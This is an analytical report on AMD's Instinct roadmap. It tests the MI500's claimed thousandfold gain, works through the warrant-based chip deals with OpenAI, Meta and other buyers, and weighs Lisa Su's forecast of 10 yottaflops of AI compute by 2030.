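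The next table divides the MI500's promised gain in the same way, taking the MI300X at FP16 and assuming FP4 remains eight times as fast as FP16.

| Source of the gain | Helios | MI500 rack with 72 GPUs | MI500 system with 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More GPUs | 9× | 9× | 32× |
| Fewer bits | 8× | 8× | 8× |
| Faster chip | 3.85× | 13.9× | 3.9× |
| Total | 277× | 1,000× | 1,000× |

In the last column, the MI500 is barely faster than the MI455X. AMD could link 256 MI455X chips and announce a 985-fold gain over the MI300X platform. If the MI300X is measured at FP8, the MI500 would need to be about twice as fast as the MI455X, which seems more likely for a new generation.

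Analysts expect the 256 GPUs to occupy three racks, but AMD's footnote refers to one. A single rack, a third of that system, would have about 85 GPUs. Each would need 123 petaflops to reach 1,000 times the FP16 figure, three times as much as an MI455X delivers.

Counting by the rack can produce a large gain with very little new technology. If a company put 16 MI300X platforms into one cabinet, the cabinet would be 16 times as fast as one platform. AMD did something similar in 2025 with a rack of 128 MI355X chips. TechRadar's *AMD sheds more light on 128 GPU MI355X DLC rack* gave its speed as 2.6 exaflops at FP4. That is twice the 1.3 exaflops that the brochure's figures add up to, presumably because it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Even at 1.3 exaflops, the rack's FP4 speed was 123 times an MI300X platform's FP16 speed. Yet Chen and colleagues pointed out that the rack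 was only 16 separate servers with no shared scale-up network.

### Why the claim doubled in July

At the Helios launch in July 2026, AMD raised the promised gain to more than 2,000 times, according to Günsch in *AMD Instinct und Helios*. He took this as a sign that the MI500 would improve even more than AMD had expected.

That may be right, but AMD could also have doubled the number without changing the chip. A rack of 20.9 exaflops is 1,000 times as fast as an MI300X platform at FP8 and 2,000 times as fast at FP16. Using more GPUs or switching from peak speed to tokens per second would have the same effect. Günsch's report gives neither a precision nor a GPU count, so the new figure is no easier to interpret than the old one.

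### What is known about the MI500

AMD says the MI500 will use CDNA 6, the architecture after the MI455X's CDNA 5, and that TSMC will again make it with a 2-nanometer process. Its memory will be HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4. Günsch reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun sending out HBM4E samples only a few weeks before the July event, so a 2027 launch also depends on the memory suppliers being on time. AMD has not given the MI500's speed, memory capacity or power consumption.

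The chip will go into a rack called Helios 500, with AMD's Verano processors. In the July keynote, Su said Verano would use low-power memory and have a faster connection to the GPUs, according to the transcript *Advancing AI 2026* (2026).

In November 2025, AMD planned to use Vulcano, the networking card now in Helios, in its 2027 rack as well. By July, it had replaced Vulcano in that plan with two new designs, Como and Monza.

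The biggest change will probably be the number of GPUs that share a scale-up network. According to Futurum Group, AMD has promised a larger group and a mix of copper and optical links but hasn't given a number. Shan and colleagues expect 256 GPUs across three racks, and in June 2025 their firm had already forecast a 256-GPU system. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 GPUs, Verano CPUs* reported the same number from a leak and expected the system in late 2027 and large-scale production in 2028.

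A group of 256 GPUs would also fit the switches. Each GPU in Helios has 72 lanes to the scale-up network, and each switch chip has 512. Connecting a switch to 256 GPUs with two lanes each would use all 512, and 36 switches would provide every GPU with its 72 lanes. AMD could therefore more than triple the group without adding a second level of switches, at least at Helios's current speed.

The cables are a harder problem, since Helios already needs hundreds of retimers for the copper inside one cabinet. Shan and colleagues expect AMD to move to co-packaged copper, in which the cables attach directly to the chip's package, or to co-packaged optics, in which parts inside the package turn the electrical signals into light. Either way, the signal avoids crossing a circuit board, and light can also travel between racks with little loss. But AMD would be introducing this technology only about a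 year after its first rack-scale system.

Su predicted that the MI500 would be Instinct's largest generational leap so far and would give AMD the lead in scale-up computing, according to Fierce Network. AMD plans the MI600 for 2028, in a Helios 600 rack with processors code-named Ferrara and another new set of network chips. It has disclosed almost nothing else about the chip.

### How the MI500 compares with Nvidia's plans

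Nvidia's competing system for late 2027, the NVL576 with Rubin Ultra chips, should reach 14,400 petaflops at FP4, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 1,377 times the speed of an MI300X platform at FP16. The 14,400 petaflops probably include the data compression that Nvidia counts in Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops. If dense arithmetic is 30% slower, as it is on Rubin, the system would reach about 10,100 petaflops, or 964 times the MI300X platform's speed. AMD's thousandfold gain could therefore put it level with Nvidia, or well ahead if AMD's baseline was FP8.

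Nvidia's numbers need the same care. Chen and colleagues count 144 chips in the NVL576, each made from several pieces of silicon, although the name suggests 576 GPUs. Vera Rubin's MLPerf gain of up to 3.7 times over GB300 is also a best case, but it is more useful because a customer running a similar service can expect a gain close to that.

AMD publishes results of this kind too, and they show how much depends on the choice of measure. For the step from the MI355X to the MI455X and Helios, all of these figures are available:

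| Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|
| Peak FP4 speed per GPU | 4× |
| AMD's forecast in June 2025 | Up to 10× |
| Tokens per dollar | Up to 18× |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 4× to 34×, depending on the load |
| Peak FP4 speed, rack against eight-GPU platform | 36× |

The tenfold forecast comes from TechRadar's *AMD gets ready for Nvidia's Vera Rubin and 2026*. Su gave the tokens-per-dollar figure in July. If the figures of 18 and 34 are for the same load, AMD assumed that an MI455X costs about 1.9 times as much to use as an MI355X.

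### What would tell a buyer more

Memory bandwidth, which usually limits text generation, has grown less than peak speed. The table compares Helios with the MI300X platform.

| | MI300X platform | Helios | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP16 against FP4 | 10.5 petaflops | 2,899 petaflops | 277× |
| Peak speed, both at FP8 | 20.9 petaflops | 1,449 petaflops | 69× |
| Memory bandwidth | 42 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s | 40× |
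| Maximum power of the GPUs | 6 kW | 180 kW | 30× |
| Memory | 1.5 TB | 31 TB | 20× |

A single user of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would get at most 76 tokens per second from one MI300X and 333 from one MI455X, a gain of 4.4 times. For an MI500 system to have 1,000 times the platform's bandwidth, each of 256 GPUs would need about 166 terabytes per second, seven times as much as the MI455X has. AMD has disclosed nothing that suggests an increase of that size.

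The most useful figures would be tokens per dollar and tokens per kilowatt-hour, for a named model at a stated accuracy and response speed. These account for the number of chips, their price and the electricity they use, so it doesn't matter whether the seller counts by the GPU or the rack. Measuring them requires real machines. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* calls AMD's estimate of tokens per dollar for Helios "directional" until someone benchmarks the systems in production, and an estimate for the MI500 would be even weaker.

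AMD's own target for energy efficiency is far below a 1,000-fold gain. It wants its racks to be 20 times as efficient in 2030 as they were in 2024. By AMD's calculation, a model that needed more than 275 racks to train would then need less than one, and 95% less electricity. Since the number of racks would fall by a factor of 275 but the electricity only by a factor of 20, the new rack would use about 14 times as much electricity for the job as each old one.

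## What have OpenAI and other large buyers committed to?

AMD's largest customers have announced plans for up to about 14 gigawatts of its AI chips, but only 2 gigawatts are publicly known to be binding. OpenAI and Meta account for 12 of the 14. Each can also earn up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, and at $600 a share, they would probably cover most of the cost of the racks.

These orders use gigawatts to measure the electrical power of the computers the buyer installs. One gigawatt is enough for about 4,100 Helios racks at 245 kilowatts each, or 294,000 GPUs. Measuring by power lets a contract cover several generations of chips before anyone knows their speeds or prices.

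| Buyer | Announced size | Known to be binding | Planned start | AMD shares on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 GW | 1 GW | Second half of 2026 | Up to 160 million |
| Meta | 6 GW | 1 GW | Second half of 2026 | Up to 160 million |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 GW | Not disclosed | First half of 2027 | None announced |
| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs at first, about 0.17 GW | Not disclosed | Third quarter of 2026 | None announced |
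| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None announced |

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

AMD (2025) announced on 6 October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several years. The first gigawatt would use the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, and installation would begin in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined Su on stage at CES three months later.

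AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the US securities regulator, describes a binding commitment for only the first gigawatt, although the announcement reads like a firm order for all 6. To encourage OpenAI to buy the other five, AMD gave it a warrant, which is a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price once OpenAI meets certain conditions. In the warrant's text, AMD calls it "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply contract and an incentive to make "substantial purchases".

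### How OpenAI earns the shares

The fixed price is one cent per share, so all 160 million shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million. OpenAI earns them in several portions, called tranches. For each tranche:

1. OpenAI, or an approved third party, buys enough AMD chips. The first tranche requires AMD to have delivered 1 gigawatt, and the last requires purchases of 6 gigawatts.
2. AMD's share price reaches a target. The targets rise to $600 for the last tranche.
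3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions.
4. OpenAI pays one cent per share or gives up a few shares instead. At a share price of $600, it would give up about 2,700 of the 160 million.

OpenAI loses the right to any shares it hasn't earned by 5 October 2030. It loses that right sooner if AMD ends the supply contract because OpenAI has broken it.

AMD removed the detailed schedule from the public version of the warrant, so outsiders don't know how many shares are in each tranche or what the lower price targets are. Under a hypothetical even split across six gigawatts, OpenAI would earn 26.7 million shares for the first gigawatt.

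ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* reported that the first tranche of shares would vest, meaning that OpenAI would earn it, after the initial shipment of MI450 chips. By that account, OpenAI might have earned its first shares in the autumn of 2026. AMD's filing instead requires a full gigawatt, which is thousands of racks and would therefore come much later.

AMD's share price had passed the highest target, $600, by early October 2026. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*... raised the question for Meta, whose warrant has the same target. Neither Meta nor OpenAI was due 160 million shares, because neither had bought anything close to 6 gigawatts.

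It is less clear whether a brief rise above $600 permanently satisfies the price condition. If it does, OpenAI only needs to keep buying chips and meet the remaining conditions. But if the price has to be at the target when OpenAI reaches 6 gigawatts, the last tranche is still some way off. Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion...*, valued each warrant at about $72.6 billion on 24 November, which works out at $454 per share.

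### Would the shares pay for the racks?

At $600, the shares would be worth:

160 million × $600 = $96 billion

Nobody outside the companies knows what OpenAI will pay for 6 gigawatts, partly because later generations of racks will have different prices. If OpenAI bought only Helios racks at Futurum's estimated price of $5 million to $5.5 million each:

- 6,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 245 kilowatts ≈ 24,500 racks
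- 24,500 racks × $5 million to $5.5 million ≈ $122 billion to $135 billion

The shares would then cover 71 to 78% of the purchase price. That percentage would be higher if the 6 gigawatts include the power for cooling the data centers, since OpenAI would need fewer racks. If a sixth of the power went to cooling, for example, the racks would cost $102 billion to $112 billion, and the shares would cover 86 to 94% of that.

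Shan and colleagues estimated in July that the rebate could reach nearly 105%, which would in effect return the full purchase price of the racks plus almost 5%. They assume that AMD's share price reaches $600 and that the customer buys enough computing power to earn every share. Dividing the shares' value of $96 billion by 1.05 gives a purchase price of about $91 billion, or $3.7 million per Helios rack. The per-rack figure is well below Futurum's estimate but above the $3 million that TechRadar gave in 2025.

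AMD's own revenue outlook lies in between. According to a summary by VectorShift, AMD said on its November 2025 results call that the OpenAI agreement could bring in "well over $100 billion" in the next few years. If that covers all 6 gigawatts, the rebate at a $600 share price would be less than 96%.

The table shows how the rebate changes with AMD's share price. The lowest price is from 6 January 2026, the day after Su's keynote.

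| Estimated price of 6 GW | Rebate at $600 | Rebate at $454 | Rebate at $214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $91 billion, implied by Shan and colleagues | 105% | 79% | 38% |
| Over $100 billion, AMD's outlook | Under 96% | Under 73% | Under 35% |
| $122 billion to $135 billion, from Futurum's rack price | 71–78% | 54–59% | 25–28% |

These percentages assume that OpenAI has earned all 160 million shares, so the figures in the last two columns may be too high. At a share price of $214, OpenAI would not have earned the last tranche unless the price had reached $600 earlier.

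Even so, a discount of more than half would be extraordinary for equipment that is in short supply. It would also be far larger than any plausible difference in speed between Helios and Vera Rubin. If Helios cost OpenAI half its list price, Nvidia would have to offer either twice the performance for the same money or a similar discount.

Shan and colleagues even write that with the rebate, the cost per million tokens is "practically negative". This seems exaggerated even on their own numbers. A 5% surplus on $91 billion is about $4.6 billion. Running six gigawatts of racks for a year would use about $4.2 billion of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the surplus would cover roughly 13 months of power. OpenAI would still have to pay for buildings, cooling and staff.

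OpenAI also has to pay before it gets any shares, because it receives none until AMD has delivered the first gigawatt. Racks for that gigawatt would cost $20 billion to $22 billion at Futurum's price. The rebate therefore can't help with the first and riskiest part of the purchase, unless a lender offers better terms because OpenAI may get shares later.

### Are these deals circular?

Critics often say that the money in such agreements goes around in a circle. OpenAI orders AMD's chips, investors expect AMD to earn more, and AMD's share price rises. OpenAI's warrant then becomes more valuable, and OpenAI can sell the shares it has earned to buy more of AMD's chips. Under the hypothetical even split, one tranche would raise about $12 billion at $454 per share, more than half the price of the racks for another gigawatt.

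If AMD covers much of the cost of an order with its own shares, the order is weaker evidence that people want to use that much AI. OpenAI might buy chips it would never have bought at full price, and AMD's investors could then mistake the effect of a large discount for lasting demand.

AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said in the October 2025 announcement that the agreement "creates significant strategic alignment and shareholder value" for both companies. She expected it to bring in tens of billions of dollars in revenue and greatly increase AMD's earnings per share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal a step toward the computing capacity that AI needs and said AMD's chips would help OpenAI progress faster. He gave no figures to support his claim about demand.

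The warrant's structure is a better defense than either statement. In the most worrying kind of circular deal, a supplier lends or invests cash that the customer spends on the supplier's products, and the supplier loses that cash if the customer fails. AMD provides no cash and gives OpenAI shares only after the purchases. If OpenAI stopped after the first gigawatt, AMD would keep the money from that gigawatt and the unearned shares would lapse.

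AMD takes some risk because it has to order parts long before customers pay for finished racks. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reported that AMD's inventory had risen to $11.5 billion, mainly to prepare for data center sales. If a large buyer canceled or delayed its purchases, AMD could be left with chips and memory that other customers might not want at the same price.

The more serious weakness is that the incentive depends on AMD's share price. When investors are enthusiastic about AI, the shares are valuable and OpenAI has a strong reason to buy. In a slump, when AMD most needs the orders, the discount shrinks and the shares may miss the price targets in OpenAI's warrant. The two warrants together lost about $47 billion of their potential value when the shares fell from $600 to $454. Neither OpenAI nor Meta is known to have reduced its plans as a result, but the orders are less secure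 than they would be with a fixed discount.

### What the warrants cost other shareholders

AMD had 1,630.6 million shares outstanding on 29 April 2026, according to AMD (2026). If OpenAI and Meta earned and bought all their shares, there would be 320 million more:

320 ÷ (1,630.6 + 320) = 16.4%

The two customers would therefore own about a sixth of AMD, as Colliander (2026) also reported in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. An investor's 1% stake would shrink to 0.84%, and AMD would need about 20% more profit to earn as much per share as before.

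The profit from the OpenAI order alone might not cover the value of OpenAI's shares. At AMD's expected gross margin of about 55%, racks worth $122 billion to $135 billion would bring a gross profit of $67 billion to $74 billion, before research and other costs. OpenAI's shares would be worth about as much as that profit at a share price of $454, and $96 billion at $600. The margin on Helios could also be lower than AMD's average, since AMD buys many of its parts from other companies.

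However, existing shareholders would be much richer if the share price reached $600. Someone who bought at $214 after the keynote would have almost tripled their money, and the $600 price would already account for the expected new shares. Through the warrant, OpenAI gets a large part of the gains from the order, but shareholders keep most of the gains from everything else.

AMD may also benefit in ways that this calculation doesn't include. OpenAI's engineers help improve AMD's software, and other companies may have more confidence in a chip that OpenAI uses. The OpenAI agreement may have helped AMD win Anthropic's order, for which no warrant has been announced. But there is no way to know how much of the rise in AMD's share price came from OpenAI. Strong sales of server processors also push up the share price, which increases OpenAI's rebate even if OpenAI had nothing to do with those sales.

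### How the warrants affect AMD's results

When a company gives a customer shares in return for purchases, US accounting rules normally treat the shares as a discount. If AMD sold a rack for $5 million and assigned $1 million of the warrant's value to that sale, it would receive $5 million in cash but report only $4 million in revenue. AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat the warrant in a similar way for tax, as a "sales discount or allowance".

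The cost first became a major topic in November 2026, when AMD's third-quarter results included a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the two warrants, according to Colliander. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) put the charge at 66 cents per share and linked its timing to the first MI450 shipments. A company can start to record such a cost before the shares vest, so the charge doesn't mean that OpenAI or Meta had earned any shares.

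Eastmoney describes the charge as a change in the warrants' fair value. The charge lowers AMD's profit under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, but not its non-GAAP profit, which excludes certain costs. This suggests that at least part of the charge came from revaluing the warrants rather than from deducting a discount on chips already sold.

Eastmoney's account does not show how much of the charge, if any, reduced revenue. If all of it did, AMD's revenue of $13.4 billion would have been about $14.5 billion, or 8% higher, without the warrants. Any such deduction should grow in 2027 as AMD delivers more racks to both customers.

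If AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, its GAAP profit will also depend on its share price. A $10 change in the share price alters the value of all 320 million shares by $3.2 billion, although AMD would presumably record only part of that before the customers earn the shares. A successful quarter could then produce a large accounting loss if investors responded by pushing up the share price.

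AMD reported non-GAAP earnings of $2.09 per share for the quarter. Deducting the 66 cents would leave $1.43, almost a third less. Hu was referring to the non-GAAP measure when she predicted that the OpenAI agreement would increase earnings per share, so her prediction could come true even if the agreement were not worth its cost.

The reported earnings also don't yet reflect most of the possible new shares. A charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents per share, implies that AMD divided its profit by about 1,660 million shares. With another 320 million shares, the same non-GAAP profit would have been about $1.75 per share instead of $2.09. AMD hopes its profit will be much higher by the time it issues those shares.

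### Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle

Meta's agreement, from February 2026, is nearly identical to OpenAI's. It commits Meta to buying a first gigawatt and lets it buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. To get all the shares, Meta must purchase 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price must reach $600, according to the filing text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, while OpenAI's requires delivery. Purchases by third parties count only if they are for Meta's sole benefit, so Meta cannot earn shares on computing power that someone else uses.

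AMD said in March that shipments for Meta's first gigawatt would start in the second half of 2026. Most of that order is for Meta's half-size chip, so estimates for Meta based on Futurum's rack price may be too high. The binding part of Meta's commitment is small enough for it to change its mind. If its language model team prefers Nvidia, as Shan and colleagues expect, Meta could stop after the first gigawatt and give up most of its shares.

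Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips in Helios racks. The full 2 gigawatts would be about 8,200 racks, worth $41 billion to $45 billion at Futurum's price. AMD did not give a minimum. In the same announcement, AMD said it would adopt Anthropic's Claude widely in its own engineering and product development. AMD will therefore also pay Anthropic, although surely a tiny amount compared with the price of the racks.

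Shan and colleagues include Anthropic with OpenAI and Meta when they mention rebates in shares. But AMD did not mention a warrant for Anthropic in its July announcement, and the November charge was for OpenAI and Meta alone. If Anthropic is paying without a comparable rebate, its order is better evidence than OpenAI's that Helios can compete on its merits.

Oracle placed a much smaller order but specified the number of chips. AMD said in its results for the third quarter of 2025 that Oracle would start with 50,000 MI450 GPUs in the third quarter of 2026 and rent them to the public through its cloud. Those GPUs would fill about 700 Helios racks, which would draw 170 megawatts and cost around $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion.

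The size of Microsoft's order has not been published. According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft skipped the two AMD accelerators that followed the MI300X because of unreliable memory from Samsung and poor software. Its return is a good sign for AMD. But Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's Helios racks, so the order may reflect OpenAI's needs more than demand from Microsoft's other customers.

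It also makes the orders hard to add up. Purchases by approved third parties count toward OpenAI's warrant, and AMD has not published a list of those parties. If Microsoft is one of them, the racks it buys for OpenAI could be part of the 6 gigawatts. The same could be true of racks at Oracle. The total of about 14 gigawatts leaves out Microsoft and may still count some of Oracle's GPUs twice.

### How much does OpenAI have running, and can it pay?

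OpenAI was among the five customers with Helios racks running by 3 November 2026, according to Kovar, but AMD did not say how many OpenAI had.

AMD's revenue puts a rough upper limit on the number of Helios racks sold in the second half of 2026. The MI455X probably brought in less than $1.8 billion in the third quarter. Even if Helios accounts for all the growth that AMD forecasts for the fourth quarter, its sales would be at most $5.4 billion in that quarter and $7.2 billion over the two quarters. At $5 million per rack, that would pay for 1,440 racks, or about 350 megawatts. At $3 million, it would pay for 2,400 racks, or just under 600 megawatts.

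These limits cover all of AMD's customers through the end of December. OpenAI shares the racks with at least four other companies, so it had almost certainly installed well under half a gigawatt by early December. It is therefore very unlikely to earn its first shares before 2027. It would then have to add roughly 1.6 gigawatts a year on average to earn all of them by October 2030.

Whether OpenAI can pay for that much is uncertain. ARY News cited media reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and used up $2.5 billion in cash. At that rate, the racks for the first gigawatt alone would cost more than two years of revenue, and all 6 gigawatts would cost more than 14 years of it. But those figures predate the agreement and are too old to show what OpenAI could afford at the end of 2026. They mainly show that OpenAI signed the contract expecting very rapid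 growth.

Instead of buying the racks, OpenAI can rent them over several years from a cloud company that buys them and, if necessary, borrows against them. This spreads out OpenAI's cost, and the cloud company takes on part of the risk that OpenAI will be unable to pay. OpenAI would have to compete for such arrangements with other AI companies that want the same buildings, electricity and loans.

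The analyst who asked Su about the roughly 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 also asked whether customers would have the financing. In Kovar's account, she spoke of "good visibility" into land and power but did not directly address financing. Eastmoney's report of the same call lists money, electricity and data center space among the limits on how fast AMD's largest customers can expand.

OpenAI can probably arrange payment for the first gigawatt, because the cloud companies that already work with it could afford $20 billion to $22 billion spread over a year or more. The other five gigawatts depend on whether OpenAI's revenue keeps growing and whether AMD's shares stay valuable enough to make the discount attractive. Since OpenAI has no known obligation to buy them, it would more likely slow its orders than fail to pay if it ran short of money.

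## Will the world have 10 yottaflops of AI compute by about 2030?

The world will probably not have 10 yottaflops of AI compute by about 2030 unless chips become cheaper and more efficient much faster than they have so far. Several yottaflops looks more likely. Nobody can check the forecast exactly, because AMD gave no source for it and didn't state the numerical precision, and the choice of precision alone could change the answer by a factor of two or three.

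At CES, Su put the world's AI computing capacity at about 1 zettaflop in 2022 and more than 100 zettaflops in 2025. According to Rev, she then said "we need to increase the world's compute capacity another hundred times", to more than 10 yottaflops over the next five years. In yearly growth, that is:

- from 2022 to 2025, 100^(1/3) ≈ 4.6 times a year
- from 2025 to 2030, 100^(1/5) ≈ 2.5 times a year

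So the forecast already assumes that growth will slow down considerably.

Su spoke of needing this much compute, which is not quite the same as predicting it. In the press release, AMD called the same number "projected". A day later, AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) described capacity reaching "well into the tens of yottaflops". A few minutes after Su gave her figure, Brockman told the same audience that he would love to have a GPU running for every person in the world. He said that would take billions of GPUs, and added, "No one has a plan to build that kind of scale."

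### How much AI compute did the world have in 2025?

On 8 January 2026, three days after the keynote, the research institute Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI uses financial reports and press coverage to estimate how many chips the five largest designers have sold, then compares each chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's 1.98 petaflops.

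Epoch AI's later essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million were running. The table converts both numbers into zettaflops. The two FP4 rows show what the total would be if every chip were two or three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast.

| Precision | 16 million running | 20 million sold |
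|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 20 |
| FP8 | 32 | 40 |
| FP4, at twice the FP8 speed | 63 | 79 |
| FP4, at three times the FP8 speed | 95 | 119 |

Su's figure of 100 zettaflops matches only a generous count of 4-bit compute. Many of the installed chips, including the H100, have no 4-bit circuits, so the true FP4 total was probably well below the figure in the last row. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but even 1.5 times the FP8 figure is only 60 zettaflops.

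AMD may instead have counted multiplications by zero that a chip skips, a practice that doubles the advertised speed of many Nvidia GPUs. Or it may have included PCs. The AI processor for PCs that AMD launched at CES does 60 trillion operations per second, so a billion PCs with it would add 60 zettaflops. Far fewer than a billion PCs had a comparable processor in 2025, and even a billion would supply less than 1% of 10 yottaflops in 2030.

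Su's figure for 2022 is easier to match. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since then, or 36 times in three years. Dividing 40 zettaflops by 36 gives 1.1 zettaflops at 8 bits, almost exactly Su's number. If AMD counted 8-bit operations for 2022 and 4-bit operations for 2025, a good part of its hundredfold growth came from changing the unit. The industry can't repeat that gain by 2030 unless developers learn to run models on fewer than 4 bits.

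AMD's post also compares yottascale computing with millions of machines like Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that was the first to reach an exaflop. But Frontier reached that speed using 64-bit arithmetic.

### What would it take to build 10 yottaflops from Helios racks?

Helios provides a concrete test, with its 2.9 exaflops at FP4, a typical draw of 235 kilowatts and Futurum's estimated price:

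- 10^25 ÷ (2.9 × 10^18) ≈ 3.45 million racks, containing 248 million GPUs
- 3.45 million racks × 235 kilowatts ≈ 810 gigawatts
- 3.45 million racks × $5 million to $5.5 million ≈ $17 trillion to $19 trillion

Wccftech did the same division for one yottaflop and got 344,828 racks. At FP8, which is closer to what developers use for training, all of these numbers double.

The United States uses an average of about 480 gigawatts of electricity, so the racks would need around 1.7 times that, not counting cooling. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast that all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. The forecast may prove too low, but not by the factor of seven or eight needed to power these racks.

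Nobody would build 10 yottaflops entirely from 2026 racks. If an MI500 rack reaches 10.5 to 20.9 exaflops, 480,000 to 950,000 of them would be enough. But AMD hasn't said how much power such a rack will draw, and if power rises in proportion to speed, the total power needed stays the same.

The important measure is the number of operations per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 AI clusters, found that the performance of the leading clusters grew by about 2.5 times a year while their power consumption doubled, so operations per watt rose by roughly 25% a year. AMD's accelerators improved slightly faster between the MI300X and the MI455X, at 32% a year for 8-bit arithmetic.

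The next table assumes that the world's capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 every year from 100 zettaflops, and that each year's new racks improve on the previous year's, starting with Helios in 2026. Most of the capacity in 2030 would then be less than two years old.

| Yearly gain in operations per watt | Power for 10 yottaflops at FP4 |
|---|---|
| None | 810 GW |
| 25%, the recent trend for large clusters | 390 GW |
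| 65%, the pace of AMD's efficiency target | 170 GW |
| 95% | 110 GW |

The third row holds only if AMD meets its target of making its racks 20 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2024, and Nvidia, Google and every other AI chip designer do the same. Even then, AI would need 170 gigawatts, about eight times what it used at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in January that AI chips alone drew a little over 10 gigawatts, and a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips.

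To stay within the 108 gigawatts forecast for all data centers, efficiency would have to nearly double every year. I know of no period in which AI chips improved that fast without using fewer bits per number.

 

### Would AMD's own market estimate pay for it?

In July 2026, AMD published a forecast in dollars that can be set against the one in yottaflops. The slides in *Advancing AI 2026* break down the $2 trillion market that Su expects in 2030:

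| Market | 2025 | 2030 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center AI accelerators | $200 billion | $1.4 trillion | Over 45% |
| Data center CPUs | $26 billion | $220 billion | Over 50% |
| All of AMD's markets, including PCs and embedded chips | $365 billion | $2 trillion | About 40% |

These estimates are for sales by all suppliers, not just AMD. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* noted that Su's previous figure for accelerators had been $500 billion. AMD had given that figure for 2028, when steady growth toward the new 2030 figure would put the market at about $640 billion, so the forecast rose by much less than the near tripling the two figures suggest. In October, Su raised the 2030 figure again, to nearly $1.5 trillion, according to 财联社's *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”，CPU市场需求将爆发式增长* (2026).

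If annual sales of accelerators grow steadily from $200 billion to $1.4 trillion, buyers will spend about $3.7 trillion on them from 2026 to 2030. At $5 million per Helios rack, that pays for roughly 740,000 racks, or 2.2 yottaflops.

Later racks will offer more for the money. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading clusters doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, so a dollar bought about a third more performance each year. At that rate, the $3.7 trillion would buy about 5 yottaflops, half of what Su forecast. Reaching 10 would require one of two things:

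- operations per dollar improve by about 65% a year instead of 33%
- yearly spending on accelerators reaches about $3.2 trillion in 2030, more than twice AMD's estimate

The calculation is a little too strict because the price of a rack also covers its CPUs and cables. At the $3 million per rack that TechRadar reported in 2025, the same money would buy about 8 yottaflops. So AMD's two forecasts could both be right, but only if racks are much cheaper than Futurum estimates or improve faster than they used to.

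AMD gains if people believe either forecast. Customers order early if they expect a shortage, memory makers build factories if they expect demand, and investors pay more for AMD's shares, which also makes OpenAI's and Meta's warrants more valuable. This incentive doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and belief in them could help them come true. Su was fairly modest about them in July. Asked why she expected such growth when companies were starting to limit their spending on tokens, she replied that market forecasts were unlikely to be completely accurate, according to 腾讯科技's *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力*.

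### The case that demand will be large enough

The best evidence for the forecast is that its first year has gone roughly to plan. According to an entry from 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, slightly more than the 2.5-fold growth that Su's forecast needs. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much slower than the sixfold growth of 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

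If the 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 grew a hundredfold in five years, the world would have 2 billion of them. That would be 4 yottaflops in 8-bit operations (FP8), well short of the forecast 10, but between 8 and 12 in 4-bit operations (FP4), which could meet it.

AMD argues that growth will continue because AI is changing from something people consult occasionally to something that runs all the time. An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task, and models that reason before answering use more computing power for each question. In her July keynote, Su said that training compute had grown fivefold every year since 2020. Morgan (2026) reported in *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* that Su expected inference to take 60% of the accelerator market in 2026, up from about half in 2025.

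Morgan also cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the world's AI models processed 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026. At the 21,333 tokens per second that AMD measured for each MI455X in its offline test, about 9,400 Helios racks could have processed them all. Ten yottaflops is 366 times the computing power of those racks. If 60% of it went to inference, the world could process about 220 times as many tokens as it did that month.

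Demand on this scale is possible. Su said in January that the number of tokens had grown a hundredfold in two years. Real services also run well below the speed of an offline test, and many use models that need more arithmetic per token than DeepSeek-R1.

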